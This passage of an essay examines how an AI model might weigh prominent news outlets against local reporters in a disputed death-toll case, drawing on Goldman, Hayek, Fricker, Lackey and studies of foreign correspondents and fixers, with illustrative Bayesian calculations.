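P(Y reports 12, given that X did and 12 is true) / P(Y reports 12, given that X did and 12 is false)

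If Y reprints 80% of X's stories whether or not they are true, the ratio is 0.8/0.8 = 1, and Y's report adds no evidence. If Y's editors would catch half of the false tolls and drop those stories, the ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2, and Y's report doubles the odds that 12 is right. Editors who reprint the agency's story from 5,000 km away have little chance of catching a false toll. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general and that its proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Even so, a website that automatically publishes whatever the agency sends adds no check on the number.

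The third kind of evidence favors prominent outlets most strongly. Prizes, citations by other journalists and Wikipedia's ratings are all assessments by people who are supposed to know, and the agency has plenty of them. The station probably has none, but that may be only because nobody qualified has assessed it. Goldman adds that proven experts can pass on their skills to the people they train, so a station reporter who had spent five years at the agency would deserve some credit, if the assistant could find this out.

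On interests and biases, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The agency sells to customers with opposing politics and has no obvious stake in whether the toll is 12 or 60. The station's staff may have lost relatives in the attack or may fear the armed men. So far this favours the agency, but the number it published came from a government with an obvious reason to announce a low one.

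A bias that a whole profession shares is harder for a novice to detect, because the experts agree with each other. Foreign correspondents who live in the same capital and talk to the same officials could easily share a bias. According to Miller and colleagues, such correspondents often can't reach every part of the country.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Most people can't predict a solar eclipse, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether a prediction was correct, and can learn over time whose predictions to trust. Readers can check reported death tolls the same way if an inquiry later establishes the number.

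Large outlets have a statistical advantage because they publish more reports that can be checked, which allows a more precise estimate of their accuracy. Suppose somebody checks 1,000 of the agency's old reports and finds that 900 were right. Its true accuracy is then very likely between 88% and 92%. If only ten of the station's reports can be checked, and nine were right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. However, this advantage depends on somebody checking the reports, and an outlet can become famous without anyone having done so.

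### Where the argument is weakest

The safeguards may be weaker than they look. A writer at The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, objected that newspapers almost never systematically fact-check their articles. Richard Posner, an American judge, argued in 2005 that bloggers as a group correct errors better than the established media, which can take weeks to publish a retraction. Goldman replied in a draft paper, excerpted in Man Without Qualities' *The Social Epistemology of Blogging* (2008), that bloggers depend on reporting the established media paid for, so they can't take all the credit for correcting it. Editors may also make reporters more careful without checking every fact.

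Goldman's answer works less well for the village, where a prominent outlet might be the one borrowing from the station. Safeguards also work mainly for people who can complain. A ministry that thinks the agency's toll is too high may phone within the hour, but the relatives of 48 uncounted villagers probably won't.

**Luck.** An outlet's reputation may come from its size and an early start. Goldman distinguishes being an expert from being widely believed to be one, and fame is mainly evidence of the second. Pólya's urn, a standard toy model in probability, shows how equally accurate outlets can become unequally prominent. Two such outlets start with one link each, and each new link goes to one of them at random, with chances in proportion to the links they already have. After thousands of links, every split is about equally likely, so half the time one outlet has at least three times as many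 links as the other.

A defender could accept all this and say that luck improves an outlet's reporting. The lucky outlet gets more readers and money, so it can hire more editors, and more people will notice its mistakes. This is convincing for national politics, where many readers know the facts. Few of the agency's readers know anything about the village, so a wrong toll there is less likely to harm the agency.

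An outlet's overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy on regional events. Suppose that 950 of the agency's 1,000 checked reports were about national politics and 50 were about remote provinces. If it got 874 of the first group right and 26 of the second, it would be 90% accurate overall but only 52% accurate in the provinces. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, stresses that an expert in one field may be a novice in another, even a closely related one. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts rely on their own judgment to settle a question in someone else's field. A political correspondent would be doing something similar if they decided, from long experience of the ministry, that the station's figure must be wrong. They would not be if they reported what the hospital's staff had said, because they would be relying on testimony.

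However, many of a wire agency's skills carry over from one place to another. Its reporters have covered disputed death tolls in many countries, and they know to ask who did the counting and to attribute claims they can't confirm. Its record on attacks elsewhere may predict its accuracy in the village better than its record on elections does. This strengthens the case for the wire agency more than for the newspaper in the capital, whose experience may be mostly political. The assistant also needs to know an outlet's record by type of event, which it can't learn from the outlet's prominence.

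**Links.** Links can reward an outlet that did none of the reporting, as in the four-site web. Google asks its raters to favour original reporting, and in 2022 it introduced a "highly cited" label to help readers find it. But according to Search Engine Land's *Google launches new highly cited label in search*, the label goes to the stories with the most links and citations, so a station that nobody had credited would not get it.

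Another defence is that being first is little evidence of accuracy. Google warns that what comes out first "may not be the most reliable", and the station's 60 could be an overestimate from frightened callers. This is a good reason to wait, and Google shows a notice on some fast-moving topics suggesting that people check back later. But the agency's figure also came out on the first morning, so the warning is no reason to prefer it.

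Levy doubts that Goldman's five kinds of evidence can help a novice who doesn't know whom to trust, because it takes expertise to judge whether experts are independent enough of one another, or whose interests distort their views more. In Levy's view, people use such evidence to extend their trust from sources they already believe to new ones, which works only if they trusted the right sources to begin with. A language model may do much the same. If it learned from its training data to treat the big agencies as reliable, it may also trust the outlets they cite, but it will not trust a station they don't cite, however accurate that station is.

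Levy is mainly concerned with long disputes, like the one over climate change, in which both sides can cite professors and prizes. A death toll is often easier to settle eventually, so an AI company could check which outlets were right about past attacks and give its assistant better starting points. Without such a check, prominence may still be the best guide for an assistant that knows only the two outlets' names. But this assistant has read the agency's story, so it also knows that the figure of 12 came from the government.

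## The case for trusting local reporters

Knowing that the figure of 12 came from the government doesn't show that the station's figure of 60 is right. People who would trust the station anyway give two arguments, which they often conflate even though either could succeed without the other. The knowledge argument is that people near an event are better placed to find out what happened. The justice argument is that ignoring those people wrongs them.

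### Knowledge of time and place

The knowledge argument has a well-known precedent in economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that central planners cannot run an economy well because they can never collect the knowledge they would need. He accepted that a well-chosen group of experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but he thought people overlook "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper knows which boats are leaving half empty, and an estate agent knows about a house that will be free for a month. Hayek thought nearly everyone has some advantage of this sort over everyone else. Planners can't get this knowledge from statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details that may matter.

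A local reporter may catch errors in a death toll that a correspondent in the capital might miss. Suppose a village's name on official maps covers a market settlement and two hamlets an hour's walk away, and soldiers report 12 dead after counting only the bodies in the market. Their count would be honest, but it would leave out the hamlets. A reporter from the nearest town would know to ask about them, because people there use three names where the map has one. The local reporter probably also knows which clinic takes the wounded, and may be able to tell from a caller's accent whether the caller comes from the village.

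Hayek's conclusion fits news less well than his premise does. He wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", but someone in London who asks about the attack wants a fact and has no decision to hand over. In markets, Hayek thought, prices carry local knowledge to distant people. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users all over the world save tin without knowing why. News has no equivalent mechanism for correcting a wrong toll, because a newspaper abroad usually loses nothing by reprinting it.

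He also argued that the man on the spot needs outside information to fit what he knows into a wider pattern. The station's reporters may know exactly who died in the village but not that the same group attacked three other districts that night.

Local reporters also have to face their audience after a story runs. If a local station announces 60 deaths when the district holds 12 funerals, its listeners, who include the families of the dead, will know within a week. This check works best on things residents can see for themselves. When the question is who was to blame, listeners may punish the station for an accurate report.

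### Who gathers foreign news

An assistant that picks the agency still relies on local people, because prominent outlets rely on them too. These outlets use stringers, freelance reporters paid by the story, and fixers, whom visiting correspondents hire to translate, arrange transport, find interviewees and get access to officials. Western correspondents in Africa often file stories based on what stringers tell them, according to Nieman Reports' *Africa Through the Eyes of African Reporters*.

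Bunce (2011) reports in *The new foreign correspondent at work* that 13 of the 16 text journalists in the East African network of Reuters, a wire agency, were nationals of the country they covered. At AFP, another wire agency, 11 of 13 were. Bunce also interviewed all nine journalists who were writing in English for foreign outlets from Khartoum, Sudan's capital, in August 2007, during the war in the western region of Darfur. Two were visiting, and four of the other seven were Sudanese. On 28 August, Sudan had floods, a cholera outbreak, fighting in the north and several official visits. At most one international journalist covered each of these, so the rest of the world had only that journalist's account.

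In *Unreported Realities*, Parkinson (2023) studied how such conditions shape the news. She criticized other political scientists, who often build databases of protests and killings from press reports as if the press recorded events evenly. She interviewed 15 journalists working in the Middle East and Africa, including editors, correspondents, stringers and fixers. All worked for English-language outlets, and half had also worked for local media in a regional language. For over a year, she also followed a WhatsApp group that the Syrian Democratic Forces, an armed coalition, ran for English-language journalists.

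Parkinson found that researchers wrongly assume consistency (the press misses the same sorts of events in different countries) and constancy (it pays the same attention over time). Coverage depends on which reporters happen to be there, what they can safely reach and what editors will buy. She groups the resulting distortions into access bias and editorial bias.

Access bias starts with how few foreign reporters are on the ground. One *Washington Post* Africa bureau chief, based in Nairobi, was the bureau's only member, although the paper later expanded its foreign staff. AFP stopped sending journalists to rebel-held parts of Syria, and stopped buying freelance work from there to avoid encouraging people to take the risk. Outlets increasingly fly reporters in for one event, which journalists call parachuting. Reporters who do stay may avoid embarrassing the officials they depend on. A television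 producer showed Parkinson WhatsApp groups in which members of the security elite sent out tips, and said some reporters took their stories and quotes straight from the feed.

Editors introduce bias later. A wire reporter in sub-Saharan Africa found that her stories drew many readers online only when she mentioned Donald Trump, and her editor then told her to mention his administration wherever she could. A freelancer sold a story about child marriage markets only after adding a tenuous link to al-Qaeda. An AI reading the published story could not tell that the link was added to please an editor, and might present it as part of the explanation for the markets.

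Fifteen interviews can show how these distortions arise but not how common they are. Parkinson concludes that their direction is hard to predict, so an assistant couldn't correct for them by adding a fixed percentage to every toll. Not all her findings favour local outlets. More than half of the journalists had received credible threats, and those reporting on their home country for local outlets often faced the worst.

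Local knowledge seems to matter most when other reporters are only visiting briefly. In *‘This Place Used to be a White British Boys’ Club’*, Bunce (2010) describes how the Reuters bureau in Nairobi covered the violence that killed more than 1,200 people after Kenya's December 2007 election. Andrew Cawthorne, the bureau's British chief, scorned a television reporter who had sat in the Kibera slum with hooded men sharpening machetes and boasting of murders. He said someone who went there often would know that at most one or two of them were killers. Other visiting crews kept replaying their worst footage after things had calmed down. Cawthorne had a motive to criticise competitors, but the mistake is the kind Hayek would predict.

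Local knowledge can also change what a reporter investigates. A British-born correspondent at Al Jazeera English in Nairobi planned to go to the slums to report on rising food prices, until a Kenyan producer suggested a supermarket because the middle class was struggling too.

### Local reporting at one remove

Plaut and Klein (2020), in *“Fixing” the Journalist-Fixer Relationship*, surveyed 450 journalists and fixers in 70 countries and interviewed 35. The two groups gave very different accounts of how much local workers shape the finished story.

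| | Fixers | Journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Fixer has questioned the focus of a story | 78% | 44% |
| Fixer has corrected the journalist | 80% | 50% |
| Journalists' reliance on fixers for editorial guidance | 45% say "always" | 38% say "never" |

We can't tell from the table who is right, because the respondents chose to take part and weren't matched pairs, and both groups have reason to exaggerate their own role. The interviews make the fixers' account easier to believe. A Pakistani fixer, asked to help with a story on human rights, offered the foreign journalist several people to interview and guessed correctly which one would appeal most. The journalist presumably felt in full control, even though whoever draws up the list of interviewees decides much of what the story can contain.

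The person who draws up that list may depend on someone closer to the event. Pendry (2025), in *‘Fixers’ as journalists*, interviewed 17 current and former fixers from Afghanistan. Foreign correspondents usually hired English-speaking fixers in Kabul, who often lacked contacts in the province where the story was and so hired fixers of their own. One interviewee, who called himself the fixer of a fixer, phoned relatives in his besieged home district when a foreign reporter wanted to cover it, and asked them to find someone willing to talk.

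Much global reporting is local reporting passed on by someone else, and some of it has passed through three or four people. A death toll might go from a villager to a cousin, then to a fixer in the capital, a correspondent and an editor. Suppose, for illustration, that each of those four handovers passed the number on correctly 95% of the time. It would arrive intact about 81% of the time, or about 91% if the editor caught and fixed half the errors. To justify trusting a prominent outlet over local reporters, one would have to show that its editors add more accuracy than the chain loses. They may well do so, for example by asking who counted the bodies, but the outlet's fame isn't evidence that they did.

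The chain can also hide the fact that two reports share a source. Three-quarters of the fixers in Plaut and Klein's survey had another job, and about a fifth of all respondents worked as both journalists and fixers. If the station's reporter were also the agency's stringer, matching tolls from the two outlets would be a single count reported twice.

Local pressure can also affect a wire agency whose editor works abroad, because its stringer works in the country. One Sudanese journalist told Bunce that "stories about the army have to come from the army". Of the 37 sources that AP's Sudanese correspondent quoted on Darfur, 11 (30%) were from the government, compared with 15% for a British correspondent at Reuters. Bunce analysed only 96 articles, and one person's habits can change such figures a lot. Still, a frightened stringer in the capital could easily have written the agency's story about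 the village, which has a single official source.

### Loyalties and layers

Living close to events gives reporters loyalties as well as knowledge. During Kenya's post-election violence, the Kenyan staff at Reuters split largely along ethnic and party lines. A television producer whose aunt's house had burned down wanted to write "a big critical rant" about the opposition, while a colleague was grieving over the house of a friend on the other side. Helen Nyambura-Mwaura, the bureau's senior economics reporter, thought the stories were still balanced because everyone insisted on including their own side. That safeguard requires a newsroom with people from both sides, so a station with three employees from the same community lacks it.

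Local reporters may also decide not to publish what they know. Kenya's main newspapers and broadcasters didn't name the ethnic groups involved in the fighting, for fear of making it worse, and wrote of clashes between "communities". An assistant that relied only on their reports would have struggled to say who was attacking whom. The foreign press named the groups, but British coverage in particular tended to blame ancient tribal hatred and hardly mentioned the political parties. Readers of either would have missed something important, although only the Kenyan journalists left it out deliberately.

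Relying on foreign outlets doesn't remove local bias, because the local fixers they hire keep their loyalties. In Plaut and Klein's survey, only 6.6% of fixers said they often or always told the journalist about their political affiliation, and a third of journalists never asked. A Romanian journalist interviewing ethnic Hungarians noticed that her fixer, an ethnic Romanian, was letting an old local conflict influence his translations, so she balanced his version with other information. A visitor who knew less about Romania would probably have published his version under a famous outlet's name. A biased local station at least broadcasts under its own name, so people can learn what to expect from it.

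Domestic journalists are not necessarily local to the events they cover. The Sudanese stringers in Khartoum were hundreds of kilometres from the war in Darfur. They spoke Arabic and could get officials to answer the phone, which gave them real advantages over most of their Western colleagues. One reached a rebel leader within five minutes through a man he met at a tea stand. Yet the Sudanese correspondents of AP and AFP quoted 60 sources, only one of whom was an ordinary citizen of Darfur. The British correspondent at Reuters, who had settled in Khartoum, quoted 225, of whom about 14 were ordinary citizens of Darfur. Both shares are small, but the comparison does not support the idea that sharing a nationality with the victims leads a reporter to quote them.

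Even inside one village, access varies from person to person. One of Pendry's interviewees paid a female colleague to do an interview in a place where men could not go. A British reporter in Afghanistan was puzzled that women weren't answering her questions directly, until her fixer, a man, explained that he might be the reason. A station whose reporters are all men from the market town may know little about how women in the hamlets spent the night of the attack. If a second station across the river serves a rival community and reports 25 dead, an AI can't choose between the two stations' counts by trusting the local reporter, because both stations are local.

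In the village case, the knowledge argument would justify considerable effort to find the station's page, including a search in the regional language. It gives the assistant reason to rely on the station for what people there can see, such as where the attack happened, how many funerals followed and which families lost someone, and to look for how the station got its number. If a reporter walked through all three settlements, 60 is far better supported than 12, but if two callers gave the number over the phone, the station's closeness adds little. The argument gives no special reason to accept the station's view of who sent the armed men or why, unless a witness could have seen or heard it.

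### Testimonial injustice

In Flint, Michigan, people complained that their tap water had turned discoloured and smelled of sewage after the city changed its supply. Officials repeatedly dismissed them, until academic researchers found alarming amounts of lead. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, use the case to explain an idea from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. (It also fits Hayek's division of knowledge, since residents could see and smell the water but only a laboratory could measure the lead.)

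In a 2007 book, Fricker used the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of a prejudice about the speaker's identity, such as their race, sex or class. The hearer may then miss something true. Fricker also describes the speaker as wronged "specifically in her capacity as a knower", in a passage quoted in *The Expansionist View of Systematic Testimonial Injustice*. Giving and receiving knowledge is a basic part of human life, so refusing to take someone seriously as a source of it is an insult as well as an error.

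The definition requires prejudice about someone's identity, which makes it narrower than people sometimes assume. An assistant that overlooks the station because few websites link to it may be making a mistake, but not necessarily out of prejudice, since a new technology blog in a rich capital has few links too. The charge becomes more serious if the assistant discounts the station's report because of its language, or because the reporter's name suggests a particular ethnic group.

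Fricker thought that giving someone too much credibility is not normally a testimonial injustice, since a hearer can believe one person more without believing another less. José Medina replied in 2011 and 2013 that judgements of credibility are comparative, and that an excess for one group tends to come with a deficit for another.

For the village, Medina is clearly right about the arithmetic, because the toll can't be both 12 and 60. In the earlier example with made-up numbers, the station's report favoured the higher toll by four to one and the government's favoured the lower by two to one, so the higher toll had a probability of 67%. Suppose the assistant overrates the government and treats its statement as favouring the lower toll by eight to one. The odds become 4 to 8, and the probability of the higher toll falls to 33%. The assistant's opinion of the station hasn't changed, yet it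 now thinks the station is probably wrong. Fricker could say that the station's reporters have lost an argument they should have won, but that this is bad luck and doesn't wrong them unless prejudice explains it. Medina's side could answer that it isn't luck, because a habit of overrating officials makes villagers lose such arguments repeatedly. *The Expansionist View* goes further and argues, using South Asian cases, that an excess of credibility can itself amount to systematic testimonial injustice.

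Giving someone too much credibility can also harm them. Luzzi, a philosopher who surveys these disputes, mentions Emmalon Davis's example of someone who is made to speak for their whole social group against their will. An assistant that announced "local people say 60 died" based on one radio station's report would treat the station's reporters in a similar way, and it would also ignore any villagers who disagree.

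### How the idea applies to AI

Testimonial injustice between two people requires a hearer who underrates the speaker. Kay and colleagues argue that when the source is an AI, users must also overrate the system, so that they believe it over the people it contradicts. For example, strangers who got a figure of 12 deaths from an AI assistant may disbelieve a villager who posts that 60 people died. Kay and colleagues call this amplified testimonial injustice, because the system picks up prejudices from its training data and repeats them to a huge audience while appearing objective.

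Their most relevant example is from 2023, when Kazenwadel and Steinert asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, how many people had died in particular airstrikes. For a strike on alleged Kurdish militants, it gave lower numbers on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. For Israeli strikes, it gave higher numbers in Arabic than in Hebrew. Current assistants can look up such events on the web, but if they search only in the user's language, they could still give different death tolls in different languages, now with citations.

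Recent papers describe the problem at different stages. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) describes testimonial injustice as models ranking down, mistranslating or failing to recognise contributions in less dominant languages. Any of these could happen to the station's web page. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues ran sentences from a large web archive through four filters that developers use to clean data before training and three that block unwanted output. The filters flagged mentions of some groups, including Central Americans, disproportionately often. The sentences were about these groups and not necessarily by them, so the result is only indirect evidence that a model might learn less from a region's own press.

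The choice of documents can also skew an assistant's answers. *EJAI* (2026) describes an AI tool meant to help communities think about data centres in their area. Its developers limited it to a fixed collection containing 77 corporate reports and disclosures but only 44 public comments, and they acknowledge that this may favour the companies' side. Most residents, unlike companies, have no staff to write reports. An assistant that searches only an approved list of news sites could be lopsided for much the same reason, even if nobody intended it.

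*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) requires a trustworthy system to treat affected communities as legitimate knowers. A system can fail to do this in retrieval, ranking and the weighing of credibility, among other places. *Equity Bias* (2026) adds that drawing on a wider range of sources makes a system's output more accurate. That depends on which sources the system adds, since ten stations that all repeat one rumour would make the answer worse. The justice and knowledge arguments can therefore conflict.

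### Can a ranking wrong anyone?

Outlets can lose readers and money, but it is less clear that they can suffer an injustice as knowers. If the village had an automatic flood gauge and an assistant ignored its readings, the assistant would be making a mistake without wronging anybody. The station is different because a prejudiced ranking would wrong the reporters who gathered the number and the villagers who told them what they had seen.

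The justice argument therefore doesn't always favor local outlets. A fake local site with no reporters has no claim under it, and a prominent outlet can sometimes do justice to the villagers just as well as a local one. If the agency had quoted three survivors by name, an assistant that cited the agency would have given them a hearing, although the station would have gained nothing.

The argument also covers people who work for prominent outlets. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) lists epistemic objectification among its wrongs, meaning the treatment of a knower as a mere source of information rather than as someone with a perspective and reasons of their own. Many fixers would recognise this treatment. Sanjay Jha, who had written and produced for leading Indian news organisations for nearly two decades, asked Klein what exactly he was supposed to be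 fixing: "Your toilet? Am I a plumber?" In the same survey, 60% of journalists said that fixers rarely or never get credit. An assistant that cites only the outlet that published the story continues that practice, though it can hardly credit people the outlet never named.

A ranking can be accurate on average for a class of outlets and still be unfair to some of them. For example, 1,000 checked reports from small outlets might include 800 in the national language, of which 70% are right, and 200 in a minority language, of which 95% are right. Overall, 75% are right, so a system that scores every small outlet at 75% is correct on average. But it underrates the minority-language outlets by 20 points and ranks them below a prominent outlet that is right only 85% of the time.

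This may be an injustice or just a crude estimate. Fricker held that hearers should match a speaker's credibility to the evidence, and a system with no figures broken down by language has done so. Lackey (2018), in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*, argues that this standard isn't enough because it cannot rule out two kinds of testimonial injustice, distributive and normative. The example suggests one reason to agree, since a company that could easily have separated the figures by language but didn't seems more at fault than one that couldn't. Past neglect can also distort the evidence. If other newsrooms have used the station's work for years without crediting it, a low score may match the available evidence and still underrate the station.

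An assistant can score outlets fairly and still cite them very unequally. If the agency is right 90% of the time and the station 85%, an assistant that always cites the more accurate source will cite the agency every time, even though the station is only five points less accurate. But someone deciding whether to drive through the district tonight needs the answer most likely to be true, and it would be wrong to give them a worse one so that the station gets its share of citations. The assistant can give fairness more weight when doing so doesn't make the answer worse, for example by citing the station when both outlets report the same fact and the station had it first.

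In the village case, the justice argument would justify holding the station's count to the same standard as the government's, asking how each count was made, and crediting the station whenever the assistant uses its work. It would also give AI companies a reason to spend money on learning about similar outlets. It would not justify telling the user that 60 people died, because correcting for too little credibility means giving the station only as much as its record and methods deserve, which might be modest.

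An AI should probably credit only the station by name, unless its reporters want to be named too. Of the fixers whom Plaut and Klein surveyed, 48% always wanted public credit and another 38% wanted it only sometimes, partly because fixers stay behind when the foreign journalist goes home. One of Pendry's interviewees had repeatedly asked a major American newspaper to leave his name off sensitive stories. After the paper printed his name, someone shot at him in the street.

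## The case for judging each claim instead of each outlet

An assistant that always believes the agency, or always believes the station, has decided which outlet to trust before reading its report. People who want assistants to judge each claim reject this deference. They would ask how likely an outlet was to publish a particular claim if it were true, and how likely if it were false.

### Advisers instead of authorities

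Lackey (2018) argues in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that even the best expert is an adviser, whose word is one more piece of evidence to weigh. Lackey rejects preemption, Zagzebski's view that an authority's word replaces a person's other reasons.

One of Lackey's objections is that if each authority's word replaces all my other reasons, I have no way to choose between authorities who contradict each other. An assistant that treated both a wire agency and the national broadcaster as authorities couldn't choose between them when they published different death tolls, even if one had counted the bodies and the other had phoned a ministry.

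Preemption also makes absurd claims hard to recognize. Zagzebski accepts that a doctor who prescribed 4,000 pills an hour could lose the patient's trust. But the dose sounds absurd only to someone who compares it with what they already know about pills, and Lackey points out that preemption sets such knowledge aside. Suppose the assistant has accepted 12 deaths on the agency's authority, and the district hospital then announces that it has 40 bodies in its morgue. The assistant should now doubt the figure of 12, but it can do so only by weighing the hospital's statement against the agency's.

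Zagzebski supports the track-record argument for preemption with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats predict green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People predict green on about 75% of trials, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Lackey answers that people could match the rats without preemption, by giving the source so much weight that it always wins. They could do even better by following the source except when they know it is wrong. Suppose the agency gets 90 of 100 death tolls right, but only four of the ten that rest solely on a government's word. An assistant that looked for other evidence in those ten cases and got seven right would score 93 overall. A defender of preemption could say that the agency was never an authority on those ten. But the assistant had to examine the agency's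 evidence to find that out, as Lackey recommends.

Hexsel defends a narrower version of preemption, under which a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. If those cases include every story whose only source has a stake in it, the two sides would give an assistant much the same advice about disputed death tolls.

Lackey expects more from an adviser than a correct answer. In one of her examples, a cancer specialist tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer. The specialist hasn't seen the test results and is relying entirely on a brief word from a competent colleague. She may well know the diagnosis is right, but she can't answer the patient's questions about it, and Lackey thinks an expert should not flatly assert something on that basis. A correspondent in the capital who has only the ministry's figure is in the same position, and so is an assistant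 that has read only the correspondent's story.

Lackey also suggests choosing advisers by how clearly they explain things and how open-minded they are, since a layperson can often judge these qualities without knowing who is right. This is good advice for a family facing a medical decision, but it would not help much with a death toll, because a ministry's spokesman can explain a wrong figure clearly and patiently.

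### Bayes' rule for news reports

An assistant that weighs reports needs a rule for how much each one should count. The usual rule is Bayes' rule, which in its odds form is

odds after a report = odds before it × P(report, given that the claim is true) / P(report, given that the claim is false)

Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 makes the claim more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of 1 leaves its probability unchanged.

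Suppose that, a week after the first attack, someone asks whether armed men attacked a second village last night. Attacks are fairly common there, so the assistant starts with a probability of 0.2, or odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The reporting rates below are made up.

| | Chance of reporting a real attack | Chance of reporting a false one | Ratio if it reports | Ratio if it is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
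| Local outlet | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8/0.1 = 8 | 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 |
| Prominent outlet | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.3/0.01 = 30 | 0.7/0.99 = 0.71 |

Multiplying the starting odds by the right ratios gives the assistant's answer in each case.

| What the assistant finds | Odds | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent reports | 0.25 × 8 × 30 = 60 | 0.98 |
| A prominent report and local silence | 0.25 × 30 × 0.22 = 1.67 | 0.63 |
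| A local report and prominent silence | 0.25 × 8 × 0.71 = 1.41 | 0.59 |
| Silence from both | 0.25 × 0.22 × 0.71 = 0.04 | 0.04 |

A report from the prominent outlet is much stronger evidence here than a local one, because the prominent outlet almost never reports an attack that didn't happen. But it misses 70% of real attacks, so the absence of a prominent report is only weak evidence that there was no attack. From the local report alone, the assistant would put the probability of an attack at 0.67, and finding no prominent story lowers that only to 0.59. An assistant that refuses to believe the local report until the prominent outlet confirms it gives far too much weight to the missing confirmation.

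The false-report rate matters a great deal but is hard to measure. If the local outlet reported false attacks with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, its ratio would fall to 4, and its report alone would leave the probability at 0.5. At a rate of 0.05, the ratio would be 16 and the probability 0.8. The starting probability also matters. In a peaceful district where it was 0.02, a local report would raise it to only 0.14 and a prominent report to 0.38.

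Rates also depend on the event. The prominent outlet may miss 70% of all attacks but only 10% of those that kill dozens of people. Its silence about a large attack would then have a ratio of 0.1/0.99, or about 0.1. With the other numbers unchanged, a local report of 60 deaths and silence from the prominent outlet would leave the probability at 0.17. That would be too low on the first morning, when the prominent outlet may not have heard the news yet.

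### Attacks that no outlet reported

If every outlet misses some events, researchers who count attacks from news reports will count too few. The political scientist Scott Cook and three co-authors published a statistical model in 2017 that corrects for this when several sources cover the same area. It jointly estimates how likely an event was and how likely each source was to miss it. In its general form, the model uses separate predictors for each, so a researcher could let the chance of an attack depend on poverty and an agency's chance of missing it depend on the distance from the capital.

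A simpler calculation shows how the overlap between sources can help estimate how many events they all missed. Suppose local outlets report 80 attacks in a year, the agency reports 30, and 24 attacks appear on both lists. The agency reported 24 of the 80 attacks on the local list, or 30%. If it reported 30% of all attacks, its 30 reports imply that there were about 100. The two lists together contain 86 attacks, so about 14 went unreported.

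This works only if the outlets invent nothing and find out about attacks independently. If the agency learned of all its 30 attacks from the local press, all 30 would be on both lists, and the calculation would give a total of 80 even if the local press had missed some attacks.

Cook's model covers missed events but not invented ones, so an assistant can't use it to determine whether last night's rumour is true. The model could help indirectly by estimating how often each outlet misses real attacks in each region. The assistant needs those rates to judge how strongly an outlet's silence suggests that a rumoured attack didn't happen.

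### When one source copies another

The assistant could multiply 8 by 30 only because the two outlets reported separately. If the prominent outlet would have rewritten the local story whether or not it was true, its report has a ratio of 1, like the reprints of the agency's story, and the probability stays at 0.67. An assistant that mistook the rewrite for a separate report would put the probability at 0.98.

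Goldman compares such copies to a guru's blind followers, who are exactly as reliable as the guru but add nothing to his opinion. A second source might add something by bypassing the first, as when a reporter walks to the village and sees the burnt houses. It might also start from the first report but look for reasons to doubt it. Goldman concludes that a small group of reliable, independent sources can outweigh a larger group that follows a leader.

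In a footnote, Goldman passes on the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that people may assume experts are independent unless they have evidence otherwise. That would be a bad default for news, because outlets routinely reprint one another's reports.

Coady argues that an opinion taken from someone else can still be evidence. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, by Alves and Posselt, describes his example of people who repeat whatever a certain weather forecaster predicts. They may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters, and if so, their trust is evidence that this one is good. An assistant gets the same kind of evidence when an editor in the capital, who has dealt with the station for ten years, reprints its stories without checking them. In *Rumour Has It*, Coady (2006) goes further and defends rumours as an irreplaceable source of knowledge. The station's first callers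 may have been passing on rumours, and for some hours nobody outside the district had better information.

Lackey reached a similar conclusion in 2013, and Barnett sets out Lackey's argument and replies to it in *Belief Dependence*. Barnett imagines someone cheating in a logic exam by looking at the answers of three equally good classmates. Anna wrote one answer, and Beth and Chad wrote the opposite. The cheat then realises that Chad copied from Beth.

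Lackey thinks that whether Chad's answer still counts depends on how he copied Beth's. If he checked her working first, their shared answer has passed a test that Anna's has not. If he only checked that Beth is good at logic, that is still some evidence in her favour. If he would have copied anybody, his answer is worthless as evidence. Lackey attributes this to his irrational way of forming beliefs and sees no need for a general rule against dependent opinions.

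Barnett thinks the rule is still necessary, and gives an example in which Dawn tells a chicken's sex from its head movements, while millions of other people go by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, Barnett would give the two answers equal odds because the millions all use the same method, even though they are perfectly rational and may never have met. Similarly, ten reporters who each phone the same police spokesman haven't copied each other, but their reports all contain one officer's count.

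Barnett proposes a test based on predictability rather than copying. One opinion adds nothing to another if someone who knew how both people worked could have predicted it with certainty from the other. This also accounts for the cases that Lackey and Coady raise. If I know that Chad vetted Beth and approved of her, his approval gives me more reason to trust her answer, but his copying it gives me no further reason. His approval would count just as much if he were ill and missed the exam. Likewise, an assistant should count the editor's trust in the station's favor once, when it learns of the arrangement, and not again for every reprint.

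Frequent agreement doesn't prove that two sources are dependent. Barnett notes that two people who are each right five times in six will agree on at least two-thirds of yes-or-no questions because both are usually right. Shared mistakes are better evidence of dependence. Two outlets may each find the correct spelling of a village's name on their own, but if both misspell it in the same odd way, they probably didn't work separately.

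### Algorithms that score sources and claims together

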